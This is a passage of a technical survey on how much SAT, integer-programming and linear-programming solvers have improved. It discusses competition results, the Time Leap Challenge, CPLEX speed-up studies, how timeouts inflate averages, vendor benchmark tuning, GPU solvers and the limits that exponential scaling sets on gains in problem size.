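The improvement is small in most years, but Biere and colleagues find a jump every three to five years. They place one around 2006 and link it to preprocessing, though their tables give better evidence for the date than for the cause. Across the seven sets, the number of instances solved rises from 476 for BerkMin to 821 for MiniSat 2005, which did no preprocessing. SatELite-GTI, which put a preprocessor in front of MiniSat, won the 2005 competition by a big margin but solves 814 of these instances, slightly fewer than MiniSat alone. Preprocessing may have mattered more a little later. MiniSat 2008, the first version with preprocessing built in, solves 1,065 instances, compared with 866 for MiniSat 2006, though other parts of the program may have changed too.

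The next jump comes in 2016 on the older sets and around 2019 on the newer ones. The 2016 winner, from the Maple family, alternates between a mode with few restarts, which suits satisfiable formulas, and one with many restarts, which suits unsatisfiable ones. Biere and colleagues also credit local search, rephasing and more aggressive variable elimination. Local search starts from a complete assignment and flips one variable at a time to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses. Rephasing resets the values stored by phase saving. Biere and colleagues did not measure how much each technique contributed.

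The tables also list satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances separately, and the gains have shifted toward satisfiable ones. From MiniSat 2005 to the 2016 winner, solvers gained 217 satisfiable instances and 295 unsatisfiable ones. From the 2016 winner to the 2022 winner, they gained 243 satisfiable instances but only 89 unsatisfiable ones. This is consistent with crediting local search, which can find a satisfying assignment but can't prove that none exists. The shift matters to users such as engineers checking a chip, who typically use a solver to look for an input that makes the chip fail and hope the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning there is no such input. The sceptics have a better case on unsatisfiable instances, where the 2022 winner solves only 12 percent more than the 2016 winner.

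### Do the benchmarks favour new solvers?

All the Museum's curators have organised or entered the competitions, and they acknowledge that they benefit from a finding of progress. They also point out that developers tune their solvers on past competition instances. The 2022 winner, for example, is a modified version of the 2021 winner. It solves six more of the 2021 instances than its predecessor, but its developers could have used those for tuning. On instances they hadn't seen, it solves three fewer from 2022 and nine more from 2023. Differences this small between neighbouring years are weak evidence either way.

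Laurent Simon, one of the founders of the modern competitions, also objected that the way organisers now choose instances may favour newer solvers. His objection has some basis in the SAT Competition's rules, which require each main-track team to submit 20 new instances. At least ten of these must take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. Instances that are easy for MiniSat but hard for a modern solver are therefore unlikely to be included.

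Biere and colleagues respond to Simon by comparing solvers on the 2011 set, which he had suggested might show less progress. MiniSat 2008 leaves 107 of its 300 instances unsolved and Kissat 2022 leaves 51, a fall of 52 percent. On the 2022 set, the number unsolved falls from 210 to 119, or 43 percent. Developers could tune their solvers only on the 2011 instances, and the suspicion about selection applies only to the 2022 instances. The two sets show similar progress, so neither tuning nor selection can explain most of it.

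The choice of benchmark instances can still decide a single year's competition. The 2023 winner, a version of CaDiCaL that rewrites the formula with extra variables before the search, solves 53 more of the 2023 instances than Kissat 2022 does, but 72 fewer across the six earlier sets. An unmodified CaDiCaL from 2019 also solves more of the 2023 instances than Kissat 2022, 256 to 232. Biere and colleagues suggest that several teams had submitted hard combinatorial puzzles of the kind that such rewriting handles well, and ask whether this biased the result.

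Progress also depends on what people use the solver for. Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the winners of 2016 to 2020 inside programs for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. These programs call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas. The winners did no better than MiniSat, except on two families of instances. But CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin in a similar test, finding the variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment.

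### New solvers on a 1999 computer

The Museum's counts of solved instances do not translate into a speed-up. GRASP solves 7 of the 2022 instances and Kissat 2022 solves 281, yet Kissat's PAR-2 score, calculated from the Museum's tables, is only 2.7 times better, because PAR-2 gives every timeout the same penalty. One way around this is to estimate how much faster a computer the old solvers would need to match the new ones.

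The Time Leap Challenge of Fichte and colleagues comes close to that comparison. It is based on a thought experiment that Sebastian Stiller proposed for MIP. The old machine was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a 3 GHz Xeon bought in 2019. The old solvers were GRASP (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 competition. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 instances.

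| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRASP, 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff, 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege, 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| average of the old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| virtual best of the old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose, 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL, 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19, 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| average of the new solvers | 94 | 191 |
| virtual best of the new solvers | 124 | 198 |

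New solvers on the old machine solved 94 instances on average, while old solvers on the new machine solved 80. Each group's virtual best solver, which counts an instance as solved if any solver in the group solved it, reached 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

If the new machine is about 20 times as fast as the Pentium III, as Koch and colleagues estimated for a similar pair of machines, the tie means that about eighteen years of work on solvers also made them roughly 20 times as fast, doubling their speed every four years or so. Grace's competition data gave a doubling in a little over three years. Both figures apply to instances that old solvers could solve, or nearly could.

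### Better solvers gain more from a faster machine

On the old machine, the old solvers solved an average of 53 instances. Switching only to the new machine adds 27, and switching only to the new solvers adds 41. Switching both adds 138, about twice the 68 from adding the separate gains.

The new solvers on the new machine solve an average of 191 instances, more than the separate gains from better solvers and faster hardware would predict. If the two speed-ups multiply, and the instances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of difficulty, then each further tenfold speed-up adds the same number of instances. The two gains would then add up, for a total of 121 instances solved. The set's compilers in fact sampled the instances along a bell curve of difficulty, but a bell curve fitted to the other three averages still predicts only about 124.

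The new solvers must therefore benefit more from the new machine than the old solvers do. If the machine is 20 times as fast, 900 seconds on the Pentium III is equivalent to 45 seconds on the Xeon. The new solvers solve nearly half the set with that much computing, and almost all the rest with 20 times as much. Most of the instances that the old solvers can't solve in the shorter time need far more computing than that, so the same increase lets them solve only 27 more.

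Part of the reason may be that developers tune software to the hardware they have. MapleSat19 solved the most instances on the new machine, but on the old one it solved the fewest of the three new solvers. Its 77 instances there were fewer than the 84 solved by the 2008 MiniSat and only four more than GRASP, which is 23 years older, solved. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but they suspected its data structures, its policy for learning and restarts, and strong tuning towards modern hardware. The latest Lingeling also did badly on the old machine, solving 70 instances where its 2013 version solved 87. However, the 2013 version also solved more on the new machine, 186 to 179.

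Solvers' performance can depend on competition conditions in other ways. The 2016 Maple solver changes its rule for choosing variables after 2,500 seconds, half the usual time limit. In the Museum's runs on the 2002 set, it solves many instances shortly after the switch. A slower machine would do much less search before the switch, and with a limit of 900 seconds the switch would never happen.

Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same pattern appears in untuned solvers. Donald Knuth wrote a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver in a uniform style, with no special hardware tricks, and Fichte and colleagues ran both on the same 200 instances. The DPLL solver finished 6 on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while the CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. On these instances, the better method made the faster machine more useful. Preprocessing had a similar effect on DPLL. It didn't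 help on the old machine, where DPLL with preprocessing solved 4 instances, but on the new machine it raised the count from 4 to 45, more than CDCL solved on the old one.

### Weak points of the Time Leap Challenge

The experiment used one benchmark set, drawn from the competitions of 2009 and 2012. Fichte and colleagues left out newer instances partly because many were too large for the old machine, and modern solvers may have their greatest advantage on those. They also limited every run to 512 MB of memory, typical of a machine from around 2002, though giving some of the solvers 1 GB made very little difference. All the solvers ran under modern operating systems, so advances in system software helped the old machine as well. The result is a count of solved instances, so it doesn't measure how quickly solvers finished within the time limit.

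Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct, which is why Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus". On one instance from the 2012 competition, zChaff and GRASP return "satisfiable", zChaff within a tenth of a second and without making a single decision, while all the other solvers return "unsatisfiable". Biere and colleagues found nine such conflicts for the old solvers on the new machine, not counting instances for which only zChaff returned an answer. Without those nine, the old solvers' virtual best could fall from 124 to 115, and the new solvers on the old machine would win by that measure too.

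GRASP's score also looks suspicious when compared with its result in the Museum, where the solvers ran with their bugs fixed. Chaff solves four times as many instances as GRASP there, but GRASP beats zChaff on both machines in the Time Leap Challenge. GRASP also solves only three more instances on the new machine than on the old one, which could happen if many of its answers were quick and wrong. This isn't proof, because the Museum and the Time Leap Challenge use different instances. Leaving GRASP out lowers the old solvers' average on the old machine to about 43 instances. From there, the new machine adds about 40 instances, the new solvers add about 51, and the two together add almost 150. The errors probably make the old solvers look better than they were, but they don't explain the extra gain from combining new solvers with a new machine.

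### The winners since 2024

The SAT Competition has held three main tracks since the Museum's last runs. In 2024 a new version of Kissat won by a wide margin, solving 306 of 400 instances with a PAR-2 of 2,788 seconds. The runner-up solved 290, with a PAR-2 of 3,435 seconds (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024, *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*). The solvers behind it were mostly related to Kissat. *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a page by the University of Freiburg team that develops Kissat, describes the runners-up as descendants of earlier versions of Kissat.

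AE-Kissat-MAB, a Kissat variant from another team, won the 2025 SAT Competition, solving 327 of 400 instances with a PAR-2 of 2,265. Kissat came second with 321 and 2,423. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) also ranks the solvers separately on satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances. AE-Kissat-MAB's lead came entirely from satisfiable instances, where it solved 173 to Kissat's 163 and had about half Kissat's PAR-2. It solved 154 unsatisfiable instances, four fewer than Kissat.

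*Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, a research group that builds parallel solvers, reports that the 2026 winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 instances. In the parallel track, where solvers use many processor cores at once, the winner solved 300 in a fifth of the time. Satsuma removes symmetries from a formula before Kissat starts. Suppose a formula assigns ten jobs to five identical machines. Swapping two machines in a failed schedule gives another schedule that must also fail, and a solver can waste a lot of time ruling out all such copies. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that exclude many of them.

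*Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) describes a version of satsuma that adds only clauses with one or two literals. These short clauses let the solver simplify the formula, which may expose new symmetries, and satsuma can then repeat the process. Running it before CaDiCaL improved PAR-2 by 22 percent on the 2025 competition instances and by 12 percent on a collection from earlier competitions. For comparison, the 2025 winner's PAR-2 was 7 percent below the runner-up's. However, satsuma's developers, unlike the 2025 entrants, could study the 2025 instances beforehand.

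Nearly all of these winners build on code that other teams can read and modify. In 2026 the competition gave Armin Biere an award for open-source solvers that many winners have been based on, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*. A winning margin therefore mostly measures what one team has added to a shared program in a year or two, and is a poor measure of total progress.

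The winners' counts of 306, 327 and 276 do not show that solvers improved in 2025 and got worse in 2026, because each year had a different set of instances. The difficulty tends to rise as solvers improve, since the rules for new instances refer to what the entrants' own solvers can do. The 2026 rules allowed anything from 300 to 600 instances, and SAtRes gives only the number solved, so 276 could be 92 percent of the set or 46 percent.

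The competition's machines have changed too. The 2024 SAT Competition was the last on the StarExec cluster, where solvers had 128 GB of memory. In 2025 the organisers moved to a cluster in Munich with 30 GB per run, and several runs crashed on huge instances or long proofs. The 2026 rules specified a cluster in Karlsruhe with 32 GB and put solvers generated or tuned by AI into separate categories. Proof checking can also change the number of instances counted as solved, because solvers must supply a proof when they report that a formula is unsatisfiable, and the instance counts as unsolved if the checker runs out of time.

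The choice of instances alone can change how many a solver solves. In the Museum, Kissat 2020 solves 276 of the 400 instances from 2022 and 220 of the 400 from 2023, on the same machines with the same time limit. That difference of 56 is larger than the difference between any two winning counts from 2024 to 2026.

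## How much faster have integer-programming solvers become?

Koch and colleagues estimate that between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made MIP solvers roughly 50 times as fast, and better computers made them another 20 times as fast. A model that took 15 minutes in 2001 therefore took about a second in 2020. But these speedups are averages over only the models that the old solvers could finish. Even with a day on a modern machine, the old solvers can't finish 149 of the 240 models in the benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017, the field's standard collection.

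### CPLEX from 1991 to 2012

Earlier studies compared versions of a single program, CPLEX. Koch and colleagues summarise three on MIP, by Robert Bixby and colleagues (2004), Andrea Lodi (2010), and Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling (2013). The last column below gives each speed-up as a doubling time.

| Study | CPLEX versions | Models | Geometric mean speed-up | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
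| Bixby and colleagues | 5.0 (1997) to 8.0 (2002) | 758 | about 12 | 1.4 years |
| Lodi | 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007) | 1,734 | 67.9 | 2.6 years |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | 8.0 (2002) to 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 | 4.71 | 4.5 years |

On these figures, progress was fastest around 2000 and then slowed to about a third of that pace. *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming* (Koch, Martin and Pfetsch, 2016) attributes the burst to a backlog of published theory, especially on cutting planes, that commercial solvers were not using by the late 1990s. Practitioners had thought Gomory's cuts useless, for example, until Egon Balas and colleagues revived them. Building this backlog into solvers, which Bixby called "mining the literature", could be done only once.

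The slowdown is probably smaller than the table suggests, because of timeouts. In Achterberg and Wunderling's test, version 8.0 hit the 10,000-second limit on 732 models and version 12.5 on 87, so at least 645 models went from unsolved to solved. If the average counts version 8.0's timeouts as 10,000 seconds, it understates the gain on all of these models. If version 8.0 would have needed ten times the limit on each, the geometric mean speedup would be about 7.8, and with a thousand times the limit it would be about 22. Lodi's figure has the same weakness, since the share of models solved within his 30,000-second limit rose from 15.0 to 67.1 percent.

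Speed-ups are also larger on harder models. Bixby and colleagues found an average speed-up of 528 times on models that had taken the old version more than 27 hours, and Achterberg and Wunderling found averages of up to 78.6 times on models that were hard for version 8.0. This pattern may be partly due to luck. Reordering a model's constraints can greatly change a solver's running time, so the old version's slowest models will include some on which it had an unlucky run. Koch and colleagues tested ten random orderings of each model and found that running times varied about twice as much for the solvers of 2001 as for those of 2020 when both used one processor core.

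LP solvers improved fastest in an earlier period. In 2002 Bixby estimated that better algorithms had made LP solving about 1,000 times faster and better machines another 1,000 times, together enough to cut a year's computation to about thirty seconds. The average gain was already modest by the end of that period, with a geometric mean speed-up of 2.3 over 677 LPs from 1997 to 2001, though it exceeded 20 for models with more than 500,000 rows.

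### Solvers of 2001 and 2020 on the same machine

Koch and colleagues compared virtual best solvers rather than versions of one program. For MIP, the old virtual solver combines CPLEX 7.0 and Xpress 14, and the new one combines CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11. For LPs, they added MOSEK to both groups and COPT to the new one. All the solvers ran with default settings on a desktop with an eight-core Intel i7.

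To measure hardware separately, the researchers ran unchanged code on the i7 and on an 870 MHz Pentium III. On 33 LPs, the barrier method in CPLEX 7.0 ran 21 times as fast on the i7, with speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47. (Barrier methods approach the best plan through the interior of the set of allowed plans, whereas the simplex algorithm moves along its edges.) On 16 network-flow problems, Koch and colleagues report that the average time fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, also a factor of about 20. Clock speed had risen only four- or fivefold, so most of the gain came from other changes, such as faster memory and processors that do more per clock tick. With the i7 fully loaded, the average time rose to 121 seconds, which reduces the hardware gain to less than tenfold.

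The MIP models came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB. Koch and colleagues left out models that the new solvers could not finish in six hours and models that both groups solved almost instantly. Of the remaining 339, the old solvers finished 105 within a day on the i7. The new solvers were about 50 times as fast on those 105, and the slowest model that the old solvers could finish in a day took the new ones less than three minutes. The 50-fold speedup works out to 22 percent a year, or a doubling every three and a half years, which is close to the four-year doubling time that the Time Leap Challenge implied for SAT solvers.

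The speed-up varies widely around the average. On nine models that the researchers list individually, the total speed-up from old solvers on the Pentium to new ones on the i7 ranges from 33 to 43,725. The lowest figure is for an airline model called nw04. Old and new solvers both take about two seconds to solve it on the i7, so twenty years of algorithm research made almost no difference there. The highest is for neos1171737, where dividing by 20 to remove the hardware gain leaves a speed-up of about 2,200.

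Part of the factor of 50 comes from extra processor cores. The old MIP solvers use one core, while the new ones could use up to eight. Both groups ran on the i7, so the gain from the extra cores counts as algorithmic. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch put the average gain from running on several cores at a factor of about three. If that held here, the speed-up on a single core would be a factor of about 17. The true figure is probably between 17 and 50, because the models that the old solvers could finish are now so easy that there is often little work to share among cores. Some of the gain from extra cores still belongs to research, because developers had to redesign their algorithms to use them.

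Vendors have tuned their solvers on MIPLIB models for years, which inflates the measured speedup. Default settings may also be better now than in 2001, so careful tuning by hand might have helped the old solvers more than the new ones. However, the average leaves out every model that only the new solvers can finish, which understates the speedup.

Better algorithms made LP solvers about nine times faster. The old solvers finished 56 of the 60 test models within a day, and given enough time and memory, they can solve nearly every LP that the new ones can. Often no single LP algorithm in a given solver had become faster, but the fastest one available was faster than before. The largest gains were in the size of the LPs that could be solved. The LP with 29 million variables that took 139 days in 2009 took 16.5 hours about a decade later, on a machine with 88 cores.

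### From unsolvable to easy

On the 149 MIPLIB 2017 models that the old solvers could not solve within a day, the new ones took 104 seconds on average (geometric mean). They solved 123 of them in under ten minutes and all but two within an hour. For 105 of the models, any of the three new solvers was sufficient, so the result does not depend on picking the right one. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives 830, but Koch and colleagues decline to call that a speed-up because the old solvers' true times are unknown.

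They describe a typical history for a MIP model. At first no solver can solve it. Then a new algorithm makes it solvable, and for some years better algorithms and faster hardware both reduce the solving time. Once the model is easy, nearly all further speedup comes from hardware.

The first step depends on algorithms because very few models are only slightly too hard for a given solver. Only 14 of the models took the old solvers between two hours and a day. Most were either solved within two hours or not solved at all. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch found the same pattern with SIP, an academic solver that finished 41 of 59 test models in an hour in 1998. When they recompiled it for a machine about 30 times as fast, it finished only five more, while the models it could already solve took a thirtieth of the time.

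Supercomputers do little better. Huang, Xiao and colleagues report that ParaSCIP, a parallel solver, solved 14 open MIPLIB models using up to 80,000 cores. Runs on 103,680 cores found better solutions to another model, t1717, but did not prove that any was the best, and the model was still open in 2021. Koch and colleagues list it in their 2022 paper as one of five unsolved models from MIPLIB 2003. Meanwhile, the number of that collection's 60 models that a commercial solver could solve within an hour on a good PC doubled from 22 in 2003 to 44 in 2012.

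Better algorithms may also have begun to reduce how much MIP solvers gain from new hardware. New machines mostly offer more cores, which let a solver process more nodes at once, while most new MIP techniques are designed to leave fewer nodes to process. The old solvers finished two of the 339 models without branching and the new ones finished 25, and such models have no tree to divide among cores. By contrast, newer SAT solvers gained more than older ones from a faster machine in the Time Leap Challenge, but that machine mainly offered faster cores.

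### How a time limit can produce any speed-up

Koch and colleagues also calculated the "speed-up" they would have reported if they had averaged solved and unsolved models together. The table shows the results on MIPLIB 2017 for two time limits and three ways of counting a model that a solver fails to finish.

| Time limit | Timeout counts as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
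| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Every cell uses the same solvers, models and machine. The speed-up grows because of how the geometric mean treats timeouts. If the old solvers time out on a share *f* of the models and the new ones on none, multiplying the time counted for a timeout by *k* multiplies the average speed-up by *k* to the power *f*. In the bottom row, each tenfold rise in the penalty multiplies the speed-up by about 4.9, which corresponds to an *f* of 0.69. Raising the time limit from one hour to 24 with no extra penalty should then multiply the speed-up by 24 to the power 0.69, or about 9, which matches the rise from 37 to 335. With a limit of a month, the speed-up would approach 3,500 unless the old solvers used the extra time to finish more models.

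Keeping only the models that both solvers finish avoids this inflation but favours the weaker solver. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch imagine a program that only checks whether setting every variable to zero is allowed, on models where any legal plan counts as a solution. It would fail on nearly every model, but no rival could beat it on the ones it solved. They also warn that, because the leading commercial solvers differed by factors of up to 1,000 on single models, a careless or dishonest tester could choose models that make either of two equally good programs look 1,000 times as fast as the other.

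### Where the factor of 450 billion comes from

Some published estimates are much larger. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a history of the best-known public tests of solvers, puts the historic speed-up of MIP at a factor of a trillion but gives no derivation. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2016) gives a factor of 450 billion from 1991 to 2015, multiplying a speed-up of about 780,000 from software by one of about 570,000 from hardware.

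The software factor is itself the product of the speedups between successive solver versions. Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) multiplied the speedups from CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0 and got about 29,000. Bertsimas and colleagues extended the calculation with later versions of Gurobi, whose first release performed about as well as CPLEX 11.0.

Bixby's speedup figure of 29,000 is more than 400 times Lodi's 67.9 for the same two versions. Timeouts could explain the gap if the 1991 version would have needed about 50,000 times the time limit, or some fifty years, to solve a typical model that only the later version solved within the limit. That is not absurd for a search whose time grows exponentially, but nobody can check whether it would have taken that long.

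A chain can also overstate progress if the tester drops models that neither version solves and models that are too easy, as Bixby did. For example, version 2 of a solver might cut the time for model P from 10,000 seconds to 10, while neither version 1 nor version 2 solves model Q within the time limit. The tester drops Q and records a 1,000-fold speedup. Version 3 then solves Q in 10 seconds, where version 2 would have needed 10,000 with a longer limit. P still takes 10 seconds, so the tester drops it as too easy and records another 1,000-fold speedup. Multiplying the two gives a million. But if version 1 would also have needed 10,000 seconds for Q, the solver has become only 1,000 times as fast on each model.

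The hardware factor is harder to defend, because it compares the peak speeds of the world's fastest supercomputers, which got faster largely by adding processors. MIP solvers run mostly on ordinary machines, where Koch and colleagues measured a 20-fold speedup over two decades. The software factor of 780,000 in 24 years is equivalent to 76 percent a year, or a factor of about 80,000 over twenty years, but Koch and colleagues measured a factor of 50. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the progress was on models that the old solvers could never finish. For models that were already solvable in 2001, the measured total speedup is about 1,000, including hardware.

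Shorter chains of multiplied speedups agree better with direct measurement. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch calculated a speedup of about 1,600-fold over fifteen years by multiplying a hardware gain of 30, software gains of 5 and 3.5, and a gain of 3 from using several cores. The two software gains alone amount to 21 percent a year, almost exactly the rate that Koch and colleagues later measured.

### The public record since 2018

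Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has published solver benchmarks since the late 1990s. He ranks solvers by the shifted geometric mean of their running times, which he calculates by adding ten seconds to each time, taking the geometric mean, and subtracting ten seconds. Without the shift, cutting a running time from 0.1 seconds to 0.01 would count as much as cutting one from 1,000 seconds to 100.

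For years Mittelmann's tables compared CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress, and vendors used the results in advertising. By his account, Gurobi presented results for 99 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 models at a 2018 conference as if they were his benchmark. On that subset, Gurobi was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress. Gurobi apologised before the conference ended, but IBM and FICO, the owners of CPLEX and Xpress, had their results removed. According to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, Gurobi later returned but left in August 2024, and Alibaba's solver MindOpt left that December. Gurobi said it left because many of the test sets were too small and the benchmarks lacked the resources to detect solvers over-tuned with machine learning.

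The table shows the remaining results as average time and number of models solved out of 240, with a two-hour time limit. The 2023 tests ran on a different machine from the October 2025 ones.

| Solver | 2023 | October 2025 | Rerun with a new random ordering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gurobi | 82 s, 227 solved | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| COPT | 126 s, 212 solved | 133 s, 218 solved | 101 s, 219 solved |
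| OptVerse | not listed | 117 s, 218 solved | 173 s, 210 solved |
| HiGHS (open source) | 720 s, 159 solved | 880 s, 157 solved | 743 s, 162 solved |
| SCIP (open source) | 888 s, 137 solved | 1,175 s, 128 solved | 1,003 s, 136 solved |

COPT, from Cardinal Operations, and OptVerse, from Huawei, are among the Chinese solvers that appeared from 2019 on. Huang, Xiao and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote COPT's user guide, report that COPT, OptVerse and a newer Huawei solver, TAYLOR, held the top three places on this benchmark. CPLEX, Xpress and Gurobi were no longer on it by then. In the last public comparison, Gurobi was about one and a half times as fast as COPT. But COPT had added integer programming only in May 2021, so its developers had come within a factor of two of the leader in about two years.

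OptVerse led in October 2025 but fell well behind COPT after Mittelmann reshuffled the rows and columns of the models. The other solvers in the table became faster in the rerun. OptVerse may have been tuned to the earlier ordering, or its developers may have changed the program between the two tests. Mittelmann checks for tuning on LPs by keeping 16 of the 65 test models secret (*Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, 2025). Another Chinese solver, XOPT, takes 4.15 times as long as COPT to find an optimal corner solution on the 49 public models, but 6.63 times as long on all 65.

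Tuning a solver's settings can make it much faster. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) describes a version of CPLEX with automatically tuned settings. On Mittelmann's benchmark for detecting infeasible models (those whose constraints can't all be met), this version took 29% less time than Gurobi, the previous leader, on a closely matching machine. Such gains may disappear on a customer's own models.

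Few measurements now exist of the gains from one commercial release to the next, because most vendors' licences forbid publishing comparisons without permission. That leaves the vendors' own claims. Koch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that solvers "still provide significant algorithmic improvements with every release", but one of them works for FICO, a vendor, and they give no figure for any release. They also expect diminishing returns, because each new idea helps a smaller share of models. MIPLIB 2017 can be used to measure little further progress by the best solvers, since Gurobi already solved 227 of its 240 models in 2023.

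### Linear programming on graphics processors

As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of small cores that carry out the same instruction on different data. The simplex and barrier methods suit them badly, because both must repeatedly solve systems of equations in which almost all coefficients are zero. First-order methods avoid solving such systems. Consider an LP that asks for the smallest value of c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) keeps a plan x and a list y with one price for each constraint, and repeats two updates:

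x′ = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))

y′ = y + σ(b − A(2x′ − x))

The first line moves the plan towards lower cost at current prices, and the second changes the price of each constraint that the plan fails to meet. The numbers τ and σ set the step sizes. Each update only multiplies the matrix A by a list of numbers, and a GPU can split that work among its cores. Each step takes little computation, but the method may need a great many steps and is slow to gain the last digits of accuracy. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang built cuPDLP, a GPU solver, on a version of PDHG that restarts from time to time.

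GPUs have so far given only a small speedup on a mixed set of LPs. In Mittelmann's 2025 test of 65 models, COPT averaged 25.3 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor and solved them all. Its GPU version averaged 21.2 seconds on an Nvidia H100 and solved 64. The open-source HiGHS took 556 seconds on the desktop processor, so switching from HiGHS to COPT saved far more time than moving COPT to a GPU.

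GPUs can solve some very large LPs in under an hour. In Mittelmann's 2026 tests on a newer Nvidia B200, three GPU solvers finished a travelling-salesman model with 61 million variables in eight or nine minutes. Only one of the four solvers finished a model with 250 million variables and a billion nonzero coefficients, and it took 41 minutes. No solver completed more than eight of the twelve giant models.

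These results are usually less accurate. Huang, Xiao and colleagues give a typical tolerance of about one part in ten thousand for GPU solvers. Mittelmann tested Nvidia's solver cuOpt on 21 quadratic programs, which are like LPs but have squared terms in the objective. When he tightened the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, cuOpt took eight times as long on average and solved 13 models instead of 19.

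### What GPUs speed up in MIP

Faster LP methods give branch and cut only a limited speedup, because the dual simplex algorithm already needs only a few steps at each node after the first. Dual simplex must start from a corner of the set of allowed plans, which barrier and first-order methods do not normally deliver. Solvers can convert those methods' answers to a corner solution with a procedure called crossover, but a comparison of Mittelmann's two LP tests shows that this adds 52 percent to COPT's time and 246 percent to MOSEK's. GPU cores also handle the search tree poorly, because its nodes require different computations. A GPU could still help where the first LP takes most of the time, as it does for some of the slowest of the 149 models that only the new solvers could finish.

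GPUs already help solvers find good plans. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026) tests how soon solvers find them, on 233 MIPLIB models with a 600-second limit. It uses the primal integral, which averages a solver's distance from the best known value over the run. The distance counts as 2 until the solver has any legal plan, at most 1 after that, and 0 at the optimum. A solver that finds no plan for a minute and then finds the best one scores 0.2. One that finds a plan 10 percent off after six seconds, and the best plan after a minute, scores 0.029.

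GAMS, a maker of modelling software, can't publish results for individual commercial solvers, so it combines COPT, CPLEX and Xpress into a virtual best, mean and worst solver. The table gives results from October 2026.

| Solver | Primal integral (geometric mean) | Found a legal plan | Proved optimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cuOpt, with GPU | 0.0088 | 232 | 86 |
| HiGHS | 0.0447 | 217 | 128 |
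| SCIP | 0.0609 | 207 | 82 |
| virtual best commercial | 0.0044 | 232 | 212 |
| virtual mean commercial | 0.0122 | 226 | 180 |
| virtual worst commercial | 0.0202 | 221 | 144 |

By this measure cuOpt beats the commercial average, yet it proves optimality for far fewer models than even the virtual worst. A company that needs a good delivery schedule within minutes may not care. But Bixby, Lodi, and Koch and colleagues all measured speed-ups in the time needed for a proof, so cuOpt's results don't extend that record.

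cuOpt has improved very quickly at finding plans. In early 2026 it scored 0.0887 on the same type of Nvidia chip, and a single release brought that down to 0.0426. By October the score had fallen to a tenth of its first value, while the number of proofs had risen only from 60 to 86. Nvidia's engineers advised on the benchmark and its models are public, so some of the gain may come from tuning. The Zuse Institute Berlin team that won a 2026 contest on GPU heuristics reported legal plans for 47 of 50 test models, against 44 for Gurobi with default settings. When the team used a GPU as well as an ordinary processor, its average gap fell from 19.57 to 8.84 percent.

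Most of cuOpt's improvement came from software. GAMS also ran the October version on a B200, a far more expensive data-centre chip, though paired with a slower CPU. The primal integral improved only from 0.0088 to 0.0076, and the number of proofs fell by one.

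## How much larger a problem does faster computing solve?

When running time grows exponentially with instance size, a given speed-up adds only a fixed number of variables to the largest instance that can be solved. Hardware and algorithms together made MIP solvers about 1,000 times as fast between 2001 and 2020. If each extra variable doubles the running time, that speed-up makes room for only about ten more variables.

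### Adding to the size or multiplying it

Suppose a program needs a·cⁿ seconds for an instance of size n. The exponential base c depends on the algorithm and the kind of instance, and a depends mostly on the machine. A user who is willing to wait B seconds can solve instances up to size

n = ln(B/a) / ln c

A machine S times as fast divides a by S. The logarithm turns that factor into a sum, so the new limit is

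n′ = n + ln S / ln c

If solving time grows as cⁿ, where n is the number of variables, a speed-up of S adds ln S / ln c variables to the largest solvable problem. For S = 1,000, the gain is about 10 variables with c = 2 and about 26 with c = 1.307, the lowest base anyone has proved for 3-SAT (SAT with at most three literals per clause). If time instead grows as n³, the same speed-up makes the solvable size ten times as large, whether it was 50 or 50,000.

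The table compares five programs that can all just finish instances of size 100 today.

| Running time grows as | Size with a machine 1,000 times as fast | Size with a machine a million times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 to the power √n | 399 | 896 |
| 1.03ⁿ | 334 | 567 |
| 1.307ⁿ | 126 | 152 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 | 120 |

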